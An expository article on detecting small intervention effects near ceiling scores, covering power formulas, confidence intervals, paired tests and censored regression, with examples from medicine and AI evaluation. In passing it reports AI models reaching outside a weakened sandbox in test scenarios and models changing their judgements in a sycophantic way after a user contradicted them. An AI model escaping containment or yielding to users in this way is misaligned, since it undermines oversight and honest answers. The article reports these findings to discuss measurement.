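# Detecting small intervention effects when baseline performance is near ceiling

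## What it means for a score to be near its maximum

A ceiling effect occurs when scores cluster at or near the top of a scale, so that further real improvement changes the score little or not at all. Two groups can then get the same near-perfect score even if one is better, and an effective treatment can appear to have no effect. The problem occurs wherever people measure performance, including in school examinations, memory tests, drug trials and evaluations of AI models.

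A textbook example involves Mycin, a 1970s computer program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Cohen (1995), in *Ceiling and Floor Effects*, recalls that Mycin and human experts each received roughly 65% of the possible favourable ratings from a panel of judges, and concludes that they performed about equally well. He then supposes that both had received 100%. Equal scores would no longer support that conclusion, because a program better than the experts could have outscored them by up to 35 points when they scored 65%, but could only have tied with them at 100%.

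*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared prescriptions for ten meningitis cases from Mycin, five faculty specialists at Stanford and three more junior people there, along with the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists rated every prescription without knowing who had written it. They rated Mycin's advice acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65%. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, with a range from 42.5% to 62.5%, so "roughly 65%" overstates their result.

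The same study also contains a real ceiling. Yu and colleagues counted how many prescriptions would have worked against the organism that turned out to be the cause. Mycin, three of the faculty specialists and the patients' own physicians all scored ten out of ten, although the raters' scores for the same five ranged from 42.5% to 65%. The two measures capture somewhat different skills, since the count ignores the harm of prescribing too many drugs, but anyone who saw only the count would have called the five equal. They reached this ceiling even on difficult cases, which the investigators had wanted because ordinary patients might not have challenged the program or the doctors.

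Cohen writes that a ceiling effect, in the strict sense, requires the treated and untreated groups to be equal and both at the best possible value. In practice, researchers use the term when both groups come close to that value. A floor effect is the opposite, with scores bunched at the bottom, as would happen if the cases were so hard that neither Mycin nor the experts solved any.

The best possible score can be the lowest number. Cohen's other example is Phoenix, a planner that sends simulated bulldozers to fight fires. A new scheduling method cuts the average time to contain a fire from 20 hours to 19.5. No schedule can shorten the two hours it takes to notice the fire, the one to choose a plan, the four to drive there or the twelve to cut two stretches of fireline. Those steps total 19 hours, so a schedule could save at most one hour. The new method saves half of that, though the saving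 is only 2.5% of the total time.

Headroom is the distance between the baseline score and the best score achievable in practice. It is often smaller than the scale suggests. *Bounding Performance* (Cohen, 1995) discusses two programs that learn to sort items into classes, such as poisonous and edible mushrooms. C4 builds rules from several features, while 1R* uses only the most predictive one (for mushrooms, smell). *Ceiling Effects*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, gives their average accuracy as 85.9% and 83.8%. Taking the better of the two programs on each data set raises the average only to 87.4%. If that is the practical maximum, C4 has 1.5 points of headroom rather than the 14 suggested by a maximum of 100%. The 87.4% figure is a rough estimate of the practical maximum, since a third program might beat both.

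### Limits in the test and limits in the performer

Cohen offers two possible explanations for that narrow gap. Most sorting tasks may resemble these, in which case more sophisticated methods gain no more than two or three points. Or these data sets may be too easy, and the gap would widen on harder ones.

The same ambiguity applies to any score near the maximum, which may reflect an instrument ceiling or a performance limit. An instrument ceiling is a limit in the test that makes the recorded score lower than the true level, as when someone measures a forest with a 20-metre pole and records every taller tree as 20 metres. A performance limit is a limit in the person or model. The recorded score is then the true level, and there is little or no real improvement left to make. Psychologists call the level at which a performer's true ability flattens out an asymptote. The score alone doesn't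 show which kind of limit is present. For example, if the reaction times in an experiment cluster around one fastest value, the cause may be a crude stopwatch or the speed of human nerves.

Sometimes the answer depends on what the investigator wants to know. Phoenix could have recorded a time of ten hours, so 19 hours is a performance limit for someone who wants these particular fires put out sooner. But if the aim is to find out which scheduler is better, the same fires are a poor test, and a harder situation might show a difference. Cohen takes the second view and blames ceilings on badly chosen test problems. That explanation fits his examples but is too strong as a general rule. For example, a child who can name all 26 letters has no more letter names to learn, so a better test of letter names would not remove the ceiling.

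A hypothetical example illustrates how an instrument ceiling affects data. Five students take a test of ten questions, ordered from easy to hard. A longer version of the test would continue with harder questions. After a week of tutoring, each student can answer exactly one more question than before.

| Student | Could answer, before | Score out of 10, before | Could answer, after | Score out of 10, after |
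|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Ben | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Chloe | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Dev | 11 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Eve | 12 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Mean | 10 | 9.4 | 11 | 9.8 |
| Standard deviation | 1.58 | 0.89 | 1.58 | 0.45 |

The tuition enabled each of the five students to answer one more question, but only two students' scores rose, so the average gain in score was 0.4 of a question instead of one. Statisticians call the quantity in the "could answer" columns a latent variable, which is the underlying ability or tendency that researchers want a score to measure but that the score cannot show directly. Before the tuition, Dev and Eve had latent values of 11 and 12, but both scored 10.

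A ceiling also shrinks the spread of scores. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a student from the average, stayed at 1.58 for what the students could do but fell from 0.89 to 0.45 for their scores. The same happens in larger groups. In a bell-shaped population where a fifth of the people hit the top mark, the recorded average is about 0.11 standard deviations too low, and the recorded variance (the square of the standard deviation) is about 69% of the true one. The usual significance tests compare the difference between groups with the spread within them, and a ceiling distorts both. Censored regression, which treats a top score as "at least this much", is one attempt to correct this.

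### A model that behaves safely in 99.9% of trials

To test an AI model's safety, researchers put it through many requests or situations and measure its failure rate, the share in which it does the unwanted thing. A failure rate of 0.1% means the model behaves safely in 99.9% of trials, so a failure rate near its floor is the same result as a safety rate near its ceiling. A safety intervention is a change to a model's training, instructions or internal activity that its developers hope will lower the failure rate. When that rate is already 0.1%, an intervention can prevent a failure in at most one trial in 1,000. If it prevents half of the failures, it changes the outcome of one trial in 2,000.

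Some current models score near the maximum. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (±0.29 points) of requests that violate the company's usage policy. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives a figure of 99.78% for the later Claude Opus 4.5 and describes the test as saturated, meaning so easy that it can't distinguish the best models.

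Other tests leave more room for improvement. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Rates can also fall quickly from one model to the next. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test of whether models reach outside a deliberately weakened closed environment. An older model did so in more than a third of the scenarios, and the newest did so in about one in thirty.

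A near-perfect safety score may reflect the model or the test, and as with C4, it is unclear which. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model aces every test for a property, either you presume that it has the property "or you needed better tests". The reachable maximum may also be below 100%. In a later post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi suspects that in many of the remaining failures the model is right and the scoring rule is wrong. He gives no count, but if this were true of half of them, a model recorded at 99.8% would have 0.1 percentage points of headroom instead of 0.2.

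One lost mark in a thousand hardly matters to a student, but a model that failed in 0.1% of a million conversations would fail a thousand times, so halving the rate could matter a good deal. Percentage points make such a change look trivial, so researchers often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of success (successes divided by failures) in one group divided by the odds in the other. A rise from 80% to 90% takes the odds from 4 to 9, an odds ratio of 2.25. A rise from 99.8% to 99.9% takes them from 499 to 999, an odds ratio of about 2. The two ratios are similar, although the second rise is a hundred times smaller in percentage points.

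### What a null result can mean

A null result is a finding of no statistically significant difference, which by convention usually means a p-value above 0.05. If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed more than 5% of the time. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports election-integrity results slightly below those of Claude Opus 5 "but within the margin of error". This does not establish that the two models are equally good. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling trials with null results "negative", because the word implies that there is no difference when the investigators have only failed to find one.

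One trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but they had enrolled only 100 patients, and a calculation they reported had called for 1,800. The trial's statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size if it exists, was 5%. A test at the usual threshold finds a difference about that often when two treatments are identical, so the result gave almost no information about the difference the investigators cared about.

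But the trial's 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true effect in 95 out of 100 repeated studies.

Whether a confidence interval is too wide depends on the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest that would matter in practice, which investigators should fix before they see the data. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticise a trial that concluded that removing the adenoids was ineffective against repeated ear infections, although its interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk. The investigators had been looking for a 25% reduction, and they seem to have ruled that out. The criticism therefore depends on a smaller benefit also being worthwhile, as an 18-point drop in the risk of another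 infection plausibly would be.

A null result from scores near the ceiling may mean that the intervention had no effect, or none large enough to matter. Burton, writing for the health-evidence organisation Cochrane UK, notes that when studies of large numbers of patients find no detectable difference, reviewers can reasonably say that a treatment does not work and that further studies are unnecessary. The same interpretation applies to an intervention tried on people at their performance limit, because it had no effect on them even if it might help beginners.

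Alternatively, the tuition may have worked but the test could not register the effect. Had all five students started at Eve's level, the average would have been exactly 10 both before and after the tuition, and so would the average of five thousand students like Eve. A confidence interval would not reveal the problem. With no spread in the scores, it would close tightly around zero and look like excellent evidence that the tuition was useless. The interval would show only that the scores had not changed, so finding out whether the students had improved would take harder questions.

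A study can also miss a real effect that its test registers because the sample is too small. Altman and Bland's 1995 note gives an example that doesn't involve a ceiling. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five found a statistically significant effect, yet the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths. The solution in that case was to include more patients. Rare failures in AI models can create the same difficulty even when the test registers every one of them. If an intervention halves a failure rate of 0.2%, a researcher who runs 1,000 trials with it and 1,000 without should expect about one failure with it and two without, a difference that often occurs by chance.

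## How many observations a small effect needs near the maximum

Researchers often say that a ceiling reduces statistical power. For success rates, this is true only under a particular assumption about how the intervention works. The usual sample-size calculation for two separate groups makes the assumption visible:

n per group = 7.85 × [p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)] / (p1−p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the success rates without and with the intervention, and n gives 80% power at the two-sided 5% level.

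The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A measured difference between groups is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in that difference. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all studies would measure a smaller difference by chance and miss significance. For 80% of studies to reach significance, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger.

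The square brackets contain the variance of a single trial in each group. This variance is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% but only 0.0196 at 98%, because outcomes vary little when nearly every trial succeeds. The difference in the denominator is squared, so detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many trials.

### The same gain in points or the same odds ratio

Near the maximum, the variance shrinks and so, usually, does the effect. The result depends on which shrinks faster.

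| Success rate before | Success rate after | Gain in points | Odds ratio | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 5 | 1.22 | 1,560 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 2.11 | 430 |
| 94% | 99% | 5 | 6.32 | 210 |
| 90% | 91.7% | 1.7 | 1.22 | 4,700 |
| 98% | 98.4% | 0.36 | 1.22 | 22,000 |

If the intervention always adds five percentage points, a study with a high baseline needs fewer observations. But if it always multiplies the odds of success by 1.22, a study with a 98% baseline needs 14 times as many observations as one with a 50% baseline, because the gain in percentage points shrinks as the baseline approaches 100%.

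A fixed odds ratio is a natural assumption when an intervention shifts a latent variable. Suppose the chance of a correct answer follows a logistic curve in the difference between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. Training that raises ability by a fixed amount then multiplies the odds by the same factor on every question. Someone who already answers 98% correctly gains few percentage points, because few questions remain on which the extra ability matters.

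A fixed gain in percentage points is a suitable assumption for an intervention that repairs one specific fault. If an AI model fails 6% of its tasks, and wrongly formatted dates account for five of those six points, fixing the dates raises its score from 94% to 99%. The same fix would raise a weaker model with the same fault from 50% to 55%. The stronger model is the better one to test because it has fewer unrelated failures to obscure the gain.

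Most training and most drugs probably act more like added ability than like a repaired fault, so the common claim about ceilings is usually right. But whether it holds in a given case depends on how the intervention works. If baseline performance is 98%, an intervention would have to raise it to about 99.2%, removing 60% of the remaining failures, to be as easy to detect as a rise from 50% to 55%.

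In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026), six language models each judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, once on their own and once after a user had contradicted their first answer. After the contradiction, the share of reviews judged genuine rose by 11 to 15 percentage points in five of the models, but by only four points in GPT-4.1, which started at 92.5%. Measured as an odds ratio, however, GPT-4.1's increase was the largest, at about 2.2 compared with 1.6 to 2.0 for the others.

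If the two conditions are treated as separate samples of 200, GPT-4.1's shift is also the only one of the six that isn't statistically significant. Jittham notes that a model that appears resistant to pressure may have little room left to agree. The data are consistent with a roughly constant odds ratio but don't establish one, since the 95% interval for GPT-4.1 runs from about 0.9 to 5.6. The paper's counts of changed answers also imply larger falls in accuracy than it reports, so these figures are safer to use as an illustration.

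### Halving a rare failure

For safety tests, it is easier to work with the failure rate. Suppose an intervention halves a small failure rate p. The difference between the groups is p/2, and the two variances are close to p and p/2, which add up to 1.5p. The formula then gives 7.85 × 1.5p / (p/2)², or about 47/p trials per group.

Detecting an intervention that halves the failure rate takes about 2,300 trials per group when the baseline failure rate is 2%, and about 23,500 when it is 0.2%. In both cases, the expected counts are about 47 failures without the intervention and 24 with it. Detection depends on the number of failures, and rarer failures take more trials to accumulate. An automated test that asks one question per trial can reach 23,500 trials, but a study of human volunteers, or of AI agents that spend hours on each task, usually can't.

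The formula relies on the normal approximation, which treats the measured difference as following a bell curve and works badly when there are only a few failures. Suppose there are four failures in 1,000 trials without the intervention and none in 1,000 with it. The normal test gives p = 0.045, which looks significant. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split four failures at least this unevenly, gives p = 0.12. With groups this large, if one group has no failures, the other needs at least six for Fisher's test to find a significant difference.

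The approximation also overstates power. With 1,000 trials per group and a failure rate that drops from 0.2% to 0.1%, it gives a power of about 9%, but the power of Fisher's test is under 1%. The gap narrows as the number of failures grows. A standard correction for Fisher's test raises the 47/p rule to about 51/p. With this correction, detecting a rise from 94% to 99% takes about 250 trials per group instead of 210.

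Power analysis came to language-model evaluations largely through Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), although Miller cites a 2020 paper on power in language processing. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. He gives a sample-size formula of the same form as the one above and recommends reporting each score with a normal 95% interval, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

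That interval fails near the maximum. The standard error of a success rate is √[p(1−p)/n], so a model that passes every question gets an interval of zero width. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests for models whose true accuracy could lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

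The shortfall is worse for a model near the ceiling. At a true success rate of 98% and 100 trials, the normal interval contains the true value about 87% of the time, mainly because 13% of runs have no failures. Coverage is almost the same with 1,000 trials at 99.8%. When failures are very rare, the normal method can be inadequate even for benchmarks with thousands of examples, though Bowyer and colleagues consider it adequate at that size.

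The usual replacement for the normal interval is the Wilson interval. It is centred on the success rate after adding 1.92 imaginary successes and 1.92 imaginary failures to the data, so it always has some width. For 180 passes out of 180, *LatentMD* (2026) reports a Wilson interval of 97.9% to 100%, while the normal interval is 100% to 100%.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes the Wilson interval's coverage as close to nominal with as few as three runs, which is somewhat optimistic near a ceiling. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the interval's coverage dropped to 89% in the worst case, with 11 trials at a success rate of 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method, almost always reaches 95% coverage but is wider.

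Many evaluators instead use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the observed data. It can't help when every observation is a success, because every redrawn sample is identical. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested many methods on simulated evaluations of 15 to 100 items and found bootstrap intervals too narrow nearly everywhere. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single success rate. None of these intervals accounts for grader mistakes.

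### Graded scores

A similar formula applies to tests scored on a scale: n per group = 15.7 × SD² / (difference in means)², where SD is the standard deviation within each group. An instrument ceiling reduces both the SD and the difference in means. In the following calculation, ability is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the intervention raises everyone's ability by 0.2. The test records any ability above its maximum as the maximum.

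| Share of untreated group at the maximum | Recorded difference | Recorded SD | Difference ÷ SD | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 390 |
| 20% | 0.154 | 0.81 | 0.191 | 430 |
| 50% | 0.092 | 0.55 | 0.167 | 560 |
| 80% | 0.035 | 0.28 | 0.124 | 1,020 |

When half the untreated group has the top mark, the recorded difference between groups falls by more than half. The sample size needed to detect it rises by only 43%, because the scores also vary less. Power therefore falls less than the recorded effect does, and a study can produce a significant result while badly understating the gain. Even with 80% of people at the maximum, a large enough study would find the effect.

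The table applies only if the intervention raises ability and some people still have room to improve on the test. If either condition fails, a larger sample won't reveal a gain.

### Testing the same items twice

So far the two groups have been separate. But a researcher can give both versions of a language model the same prompts, and many studies of people test each person with and without the treatment. This pairing removes noise from differences between items or people. If people's two scores have a correlation of 0.8, detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 80 people tested twice, compared with 390 people in each of two separate groups. Experimenters who test people twice have to vary the order of the conditions, or practice on the test may look like an effect of the treatment.

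McNemar's test is the standard paired analysis for pass-or-fail outcomes. It ignores items on which both versions get the same result and compares the number that only the old version fails with the number that only the new version fails. If the intervention makes no difference, the two counts should be about equal.

When failures are rare, the gain from pairing depends on whether the same prompts fail each time. Suppose an intervention fixes half of the failing prompts and every other prompt gives the same result with both versions. Pairing then reduces the requirement from 47/p trials per group to about 16/p prompts, each tried with both versions, or about 780 prompts at a 2% failure rate. If a prompt that failed once is no more likely than any other to fail again, the requirement stays at 47/p even with pairing.

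*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing mostly cuts the variance of the difference roughly in half. If the same were true for rare failures, about 24/p observations would be needed. But Wang's data all come from tests that score whether answers are correct, and safety failures may behave differently.

Small test sets can have too few failures to show an improvement, even with pairing. *Safety Game* (2025), which uses McNemar's test to evaluate a method for making a model's answers safer, reports results on sets of 11,435, 662 and 221 items. A model that failed 2% of the 221 items would have about four failures. An intervention that fixed all four and caused no new ones would give an exact p-value of 0.125. On the largest set, the same failure rate would mean about 229 failures, and fixing even a tenth of them would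 be easy to detect if nothing else changed.

Researchers disagree about the best paired method for small tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a starting assumption about how the two models' results correlate. Arawjo found that the method performs worse beyond about 125 items. He prefers the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and is less cautious than the exact version. If no items are broken, five repaired items are enough for significance under mid-p, while the exact test requires six.

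### Repeated trials on one prompt or person

Running the same prompts many times produces more failures, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. Suppose a model always fails two prompts out of 100 and never fails the rest. Running each prompt 100 times gives 10,000 trials and 200 failures. An analyst who treated the trials as independent would report a failure rate of 2%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. But a fresh set of 100 prompts might easily contain no prompts that the model always fails, or five. Likewise, 20 trials from each of ten volunteers are not equivalent to one trial from each of 200.

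Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per prompt, person or other cluster, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between clusters. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. In the example where two prompts always fail, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 100, so the 10,000 trials are equivalent to 100 independent trials. If every prompt failed 2% of the time at random, ρ would be 0 and all 10,000 would count as independent.

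Real tests fall between these extremes. Miller measured Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as roughly 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) held the number of questions fixed and varied their sources. One test used arithmetic problems generated from templates, such as the same story with different names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. Shared sources mattered less for real programming tasks, where 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information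 as 26 tasks chosen at random. The arithmetic results come from a single small model, so the exact figures may not hold for other models.

Clustered standard errors, the usual correction, estimate the variation between clusters from the data. They are unreliable with few clusters, and with one cluster there is no variation to estimate. Qiu suggests estimating ρ beforehand from earlier results on the same kind of test. This worked well for average scores, though he didn't test it on safety failures.

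Repeated runs still help when a model's answers vary between runs. In Miller's example with 198 questions, answering each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference a study can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers per question would only reduce it to about 6.6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

Wang compared pairs of models and found that results usually varied more between answers to the same question than between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he estimates that pairing reduces the difference needed for significance from 11 points to 8. Averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

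### Stating the smallest effect a study could detect

A minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study has a given chance of detecting, usually 80%. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, it is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. Wang's figure of 11 points is only 1.96 standard errors, so a true difference of that size would be significant only half the time. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 15.5 points.

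*Memory Canonicalization* (2026) reports this figure alongside a null result. The study compared ways of storing an AI model's memories on 172 items and found a difference of 0.009, far from significant. It gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.033 and concludes that the result can't distinguish a small effect from none. It also estimates that detecting an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many items. This last estimate is less useful because the 0.009 is itself mostly noise, so the size of the next study should depend on the smallest effect of interest instead.

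*JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much AI judges change their verdicts when someone rewords their instructions. An earlier version reported no effect on judgements of factual accuracy, but the paper withdrew that conclusion after extending the study from three judges to 24. Only four of the 24 results lay within 0.02 of zero, the range it had declared negligible. The paper also counts a result as underpowered when the minimum detectable effect exceeds the observed effect. Nearly every non-significant result meets this criterion automatically, because its estimate is below 1.96 standard errors and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. Comparing the minimum detectable effect with the 0.02 threshold would have been more informative.

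In a paired study, the minimum detectable effect also depends on how often the two versions disagree. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for hidden biases in language models, assumed disagreement on 20% of pairs, which gives a minimum detectable effect of about 2.5 points with 2,500 pairs. Near a ceiling, that much disagreement can be impossible. Two versions with failure rates of 2% and 1% can disagree on at most 3% of items, which lowers the minimum detectable effect to about one point with the same number of pairs.

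A one-point improvement eliminates half of all failures when the baseline failure rate is 2%, so it helps to report the minimum detectable effect alongside the headroom (the baseline failure rate). With two separate groups of 1,000 trials and a 2% baseline, a study has 80% power only if the intervention lowers the failure rate by at least 1.4 points, eliminating about 70% of failures. At a baseline of 0.2%, 1,000 trials per group would usually be too few to detect even an intervention that eliminated every failure. Reliably detecting such an intervention takes about 7.9/p trials per group, where p is the baseline failure rate, or nearly 4,000 when p is 0.2%.

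## Analysing scores that pile up at the maximum

When scores pile up at the maximum, an analyst first has to decide whether to estimate the intervention's effect on recorded scores or on ability. In the earlier example in which half of the untreated group had the top mark, the intervention raised ability by 0.2 standard deviations but recorded scores by only 0.092. A school that awards places by test score needs the recorded difference, while a researcher who wants to know how well the teaching worked needs the difference in ability. Ordinary methods estimate the recorded difference, and more elaborate ones try to recover the difference in ability by making assumptions about the people with the top mark.

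### Ordinary tests, rank tests and dropping the top scores

The t-test compares the means of two groups, and analysis of variance extends the comparison to more groups or more than one factor. Both are simple and adequate if only the recorded scores matter. Welch's t-test also allows for groups with different spreads. But none of these tests corrects for the ceiling, which makes gains look smaller than they are. If the ceiling lowers one group's scores more than another's, it can also create a difference in recorded means between groups with the same average ability.

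Rank tests such as the Mann–Whitney test put all the scores in order and compare the groups' positions. Because they use only the order, the result doesn't depend on whether a point near the top of the scale represents the same difference in ability as a point in the middle. But everyone with the top mark ties, and a rank test doesn't give the size of the gain in ability. Unequal spreads can also cause false positives. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, cite an earlier simulation with skewed data in which a rank test reported a false difference in 49% of runs, compared with 8% for Welch's test.

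Deleting the top scores, which some researchers do because they don't trust them, makes things worse. It removes people according to how well they did, and a successful treatment puts more people at the top. In the example above, it would reduce the apparent gain from 0.092 to 0.069 and throw away more than half the data.

### Logit and log transformations

A logit transformation replaces a proportion p with ln[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% becomes a larger change than a rise from 50% to 51%. For measures with only a lower limit, such as reaction times, analysts usually take the logarithm instead.

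The logit transformation works if scores approach the maximum without reaching it. The logit of 100% is infinite, so an analyst with perfect scores has to add a small constant to the counts of correct and incorrect answers. On a 20-question test, adding 0.5 to each count puts a perfect score 1.15 logits above a score of 19, while adding 0.1 puts it 2.45 above. The choice of constant is arbitrary, and it can determine the result when many people have perfect scores. No transformation separates people who tie at the top.

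### How censored regression uses a top score

Censored regression, or Tobit regression, treats a top score as a lower bound on the person's latent score. The simplest form assumes that each latent score equals the group mean μ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The test records the latent score if it is below the maximum c, and otherwise records c.

The software tries out values for the group means and σ, and calculates how well each set of values fits the data:

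- For a score y below the maximum, it uses the height of the bell curve at that score, (1/σ)φ((y − μ)/σ), where φ is the standard normal curve.
- For a top score, it uses the whole area under the curve above the maximum, 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ), where Φ is the area below a point. Any latent score in that region would have produced the same mark.
- It multiplies these figures across all the people and keeps the values of μ and σ that make the product largest.

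Suppose the maximum is 10 and σ is 2. The chance of a top score is 31% if the group mean is 9, 69% if it is 11 and 99% if it is 15. A top score is therefore evidence against a low mean but hardly helps to distinguish between high ones. Lower scores help more, since a score of 8 is nearly three times as likely if the mean is 9 as if it is 11.

In the running example, 50% of the untreated group and 58% of the treated group have the top mark. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the maximum lies at the untreated mean and 0.2 standard deviations below the treated mean, so the model recovers the true gain of 0.2. But it adds little power, since detecting the gain takes about 500 people per group instead of the 560 needed with a t-test. If everyone in a group has the top mark, the model can't give a finite estimate of that group's mean, because raising the mean always improves the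 fit.

The method assumes that latent scores are normally distributed and, in its standard form, that the groups have the same spread. It also assumes that the ceiling comes from the instrument and not from the skill itself. This fails for a child naming the 26 letters of the alphabet, because a latent score of 31 has no meaning. Finally, it assumes a hard ceiling, where scores rise in step with ability up to the maximum and then stop. Many tests have a soft ceiling, where each further gain in ability adds less to the score. One of the earlier studies that Šimkovic and Träuble review found that ordinary regression did reasonably well until a ceiling affected more than half of the values, and that soft ceilings did somewhat less damage than hard ones.

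### Models for counts and ratings

A beta-binomial model suits the number of correct answers out of a fixed total. It gives each person their own chance of answering correctly, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. A perfect score needs no special treatment, because someone with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly gets 20 out of 20 about 36% of the time.

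Ordered logistic regression suits ratings, such as a ten-point scale of agreement. It assumes that thresholds divide a latent variable into ranges, one for each rating. The top rating means only that the latent value lies above the last threshold, much as in censored regression. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps between ratings need not be equal. The usual version assumes that the treatment shifts the latent variable by the same amount everywhere on the scale.

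### Simulations with a soft ceiling

Šimkovic and Träuble tested many of these methods on simulated data with a known true difference. They drew scores from six probability distributions and held the latent difference constant while moving both groups closer to the limit. In the main comparison, each group had 50 people, and they ran each setting 10,000 times. They mostly simulated floor effects, which mirror ceiling effects on the scales with limits at both ends. The table compares how often each test found the difference.

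| Kind of data | Best test | Largest shortfall of other tests, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma (continuous, lower limit only) | t-test on logarithms | Rank test 3, ordinary t-test 7, trimmed t-test 20 |
| Beta (continuous, limits at both ends) | t-test on logits | Rank test 19, ordinary and trimmed t-tests more |
| Beta prime (continuous, lower limit only) | t-test on logarithms | Rank test 20, trimmed t-test 61 |
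| Wald (a model of response times) | Little difference | Trimmed t-test 20 |
| Beta-binomial (number correct) | Rank test | t-test on logits 25, trimmed t-test 50 |
| Ordered logistic (ratings) | Little difference | Trimmed t-test worse |

The trimmed t-test, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores, did badly almost everywhere. This also suggests that the extreme scores carry information. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them, because other settings could make the gaps much larger or smaller. The ordinary t-test on beta prime data almost never found the difference, even far from the floor, but this distribution met only one of the four conditions that the investigators set for a ceiling or floor effect.

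Floor effects distorted estimates of the size of the difference more than they distorted significance tests. With gamma, beta and beta prime data, the right transformation kept the estimated difference close to the true one, and its confidence interval widened as the floor effect grew stronger, so an analyst would have known that the data were uninformative. With untransformed gamma, Wald and ordered logistic data, the estimate shrank towards zero and its confidence interval narrowed, which made a wrong estimate look more precise.

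This happens because a ceiling compresses the spread within the groups as well as the difference between them. In the earlier example, where 80% of the untreated group scored the maximum, a study with 1,000 people per group would typically give a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.06. This interval is correct for the difference in recorded scores but excludes the true gain in ability, which is 0.2.

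An equivalence test, which assesses whether a difference is smaller than a stated margin, can go wrong in the same way. With a margin of 0.1, an analyst would declare the groups equivalent based on the interval above, although the gain in ability is twice the margin. In the simulations, the equivalence test increasingly supported equivalence near the limit for gamma, Wald and ordered logistic data. It rarely did so for the other three distributions, and the investigators attribute this to the margins they chose. A Bayesian t-test, which compares the hypothesis that the groups are equal with the hypothesis that they differ, came to favour equality for all six distributions.

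Cohen's d, the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, also fell towards zero in every case. Researchers who pool values of d in a meta-analysis may therefore conclude that a treatment works less well in able groups when the only difference was how hard the tests were for the participants.

Šimkovic and Träuble also fitted an ordered logistic model to data simulated from the same kind of model, using parameter values from a disputed experiment on cleanliness and moral judgement. The model recovered the true difference however strong the ceiling effect was, though the intervals were wider near the limits. A beta-binomial model fitted to the same data overestimated the difference as the ceiling effect grew. Even a model designed for bounded scores can therefore give misleading results if it is the wrong one for the data. They advise against ordinary t-tests for such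 data, but concede that Welch's version can be defended if the only drawback is some loss of power.

### When one group is more spread out

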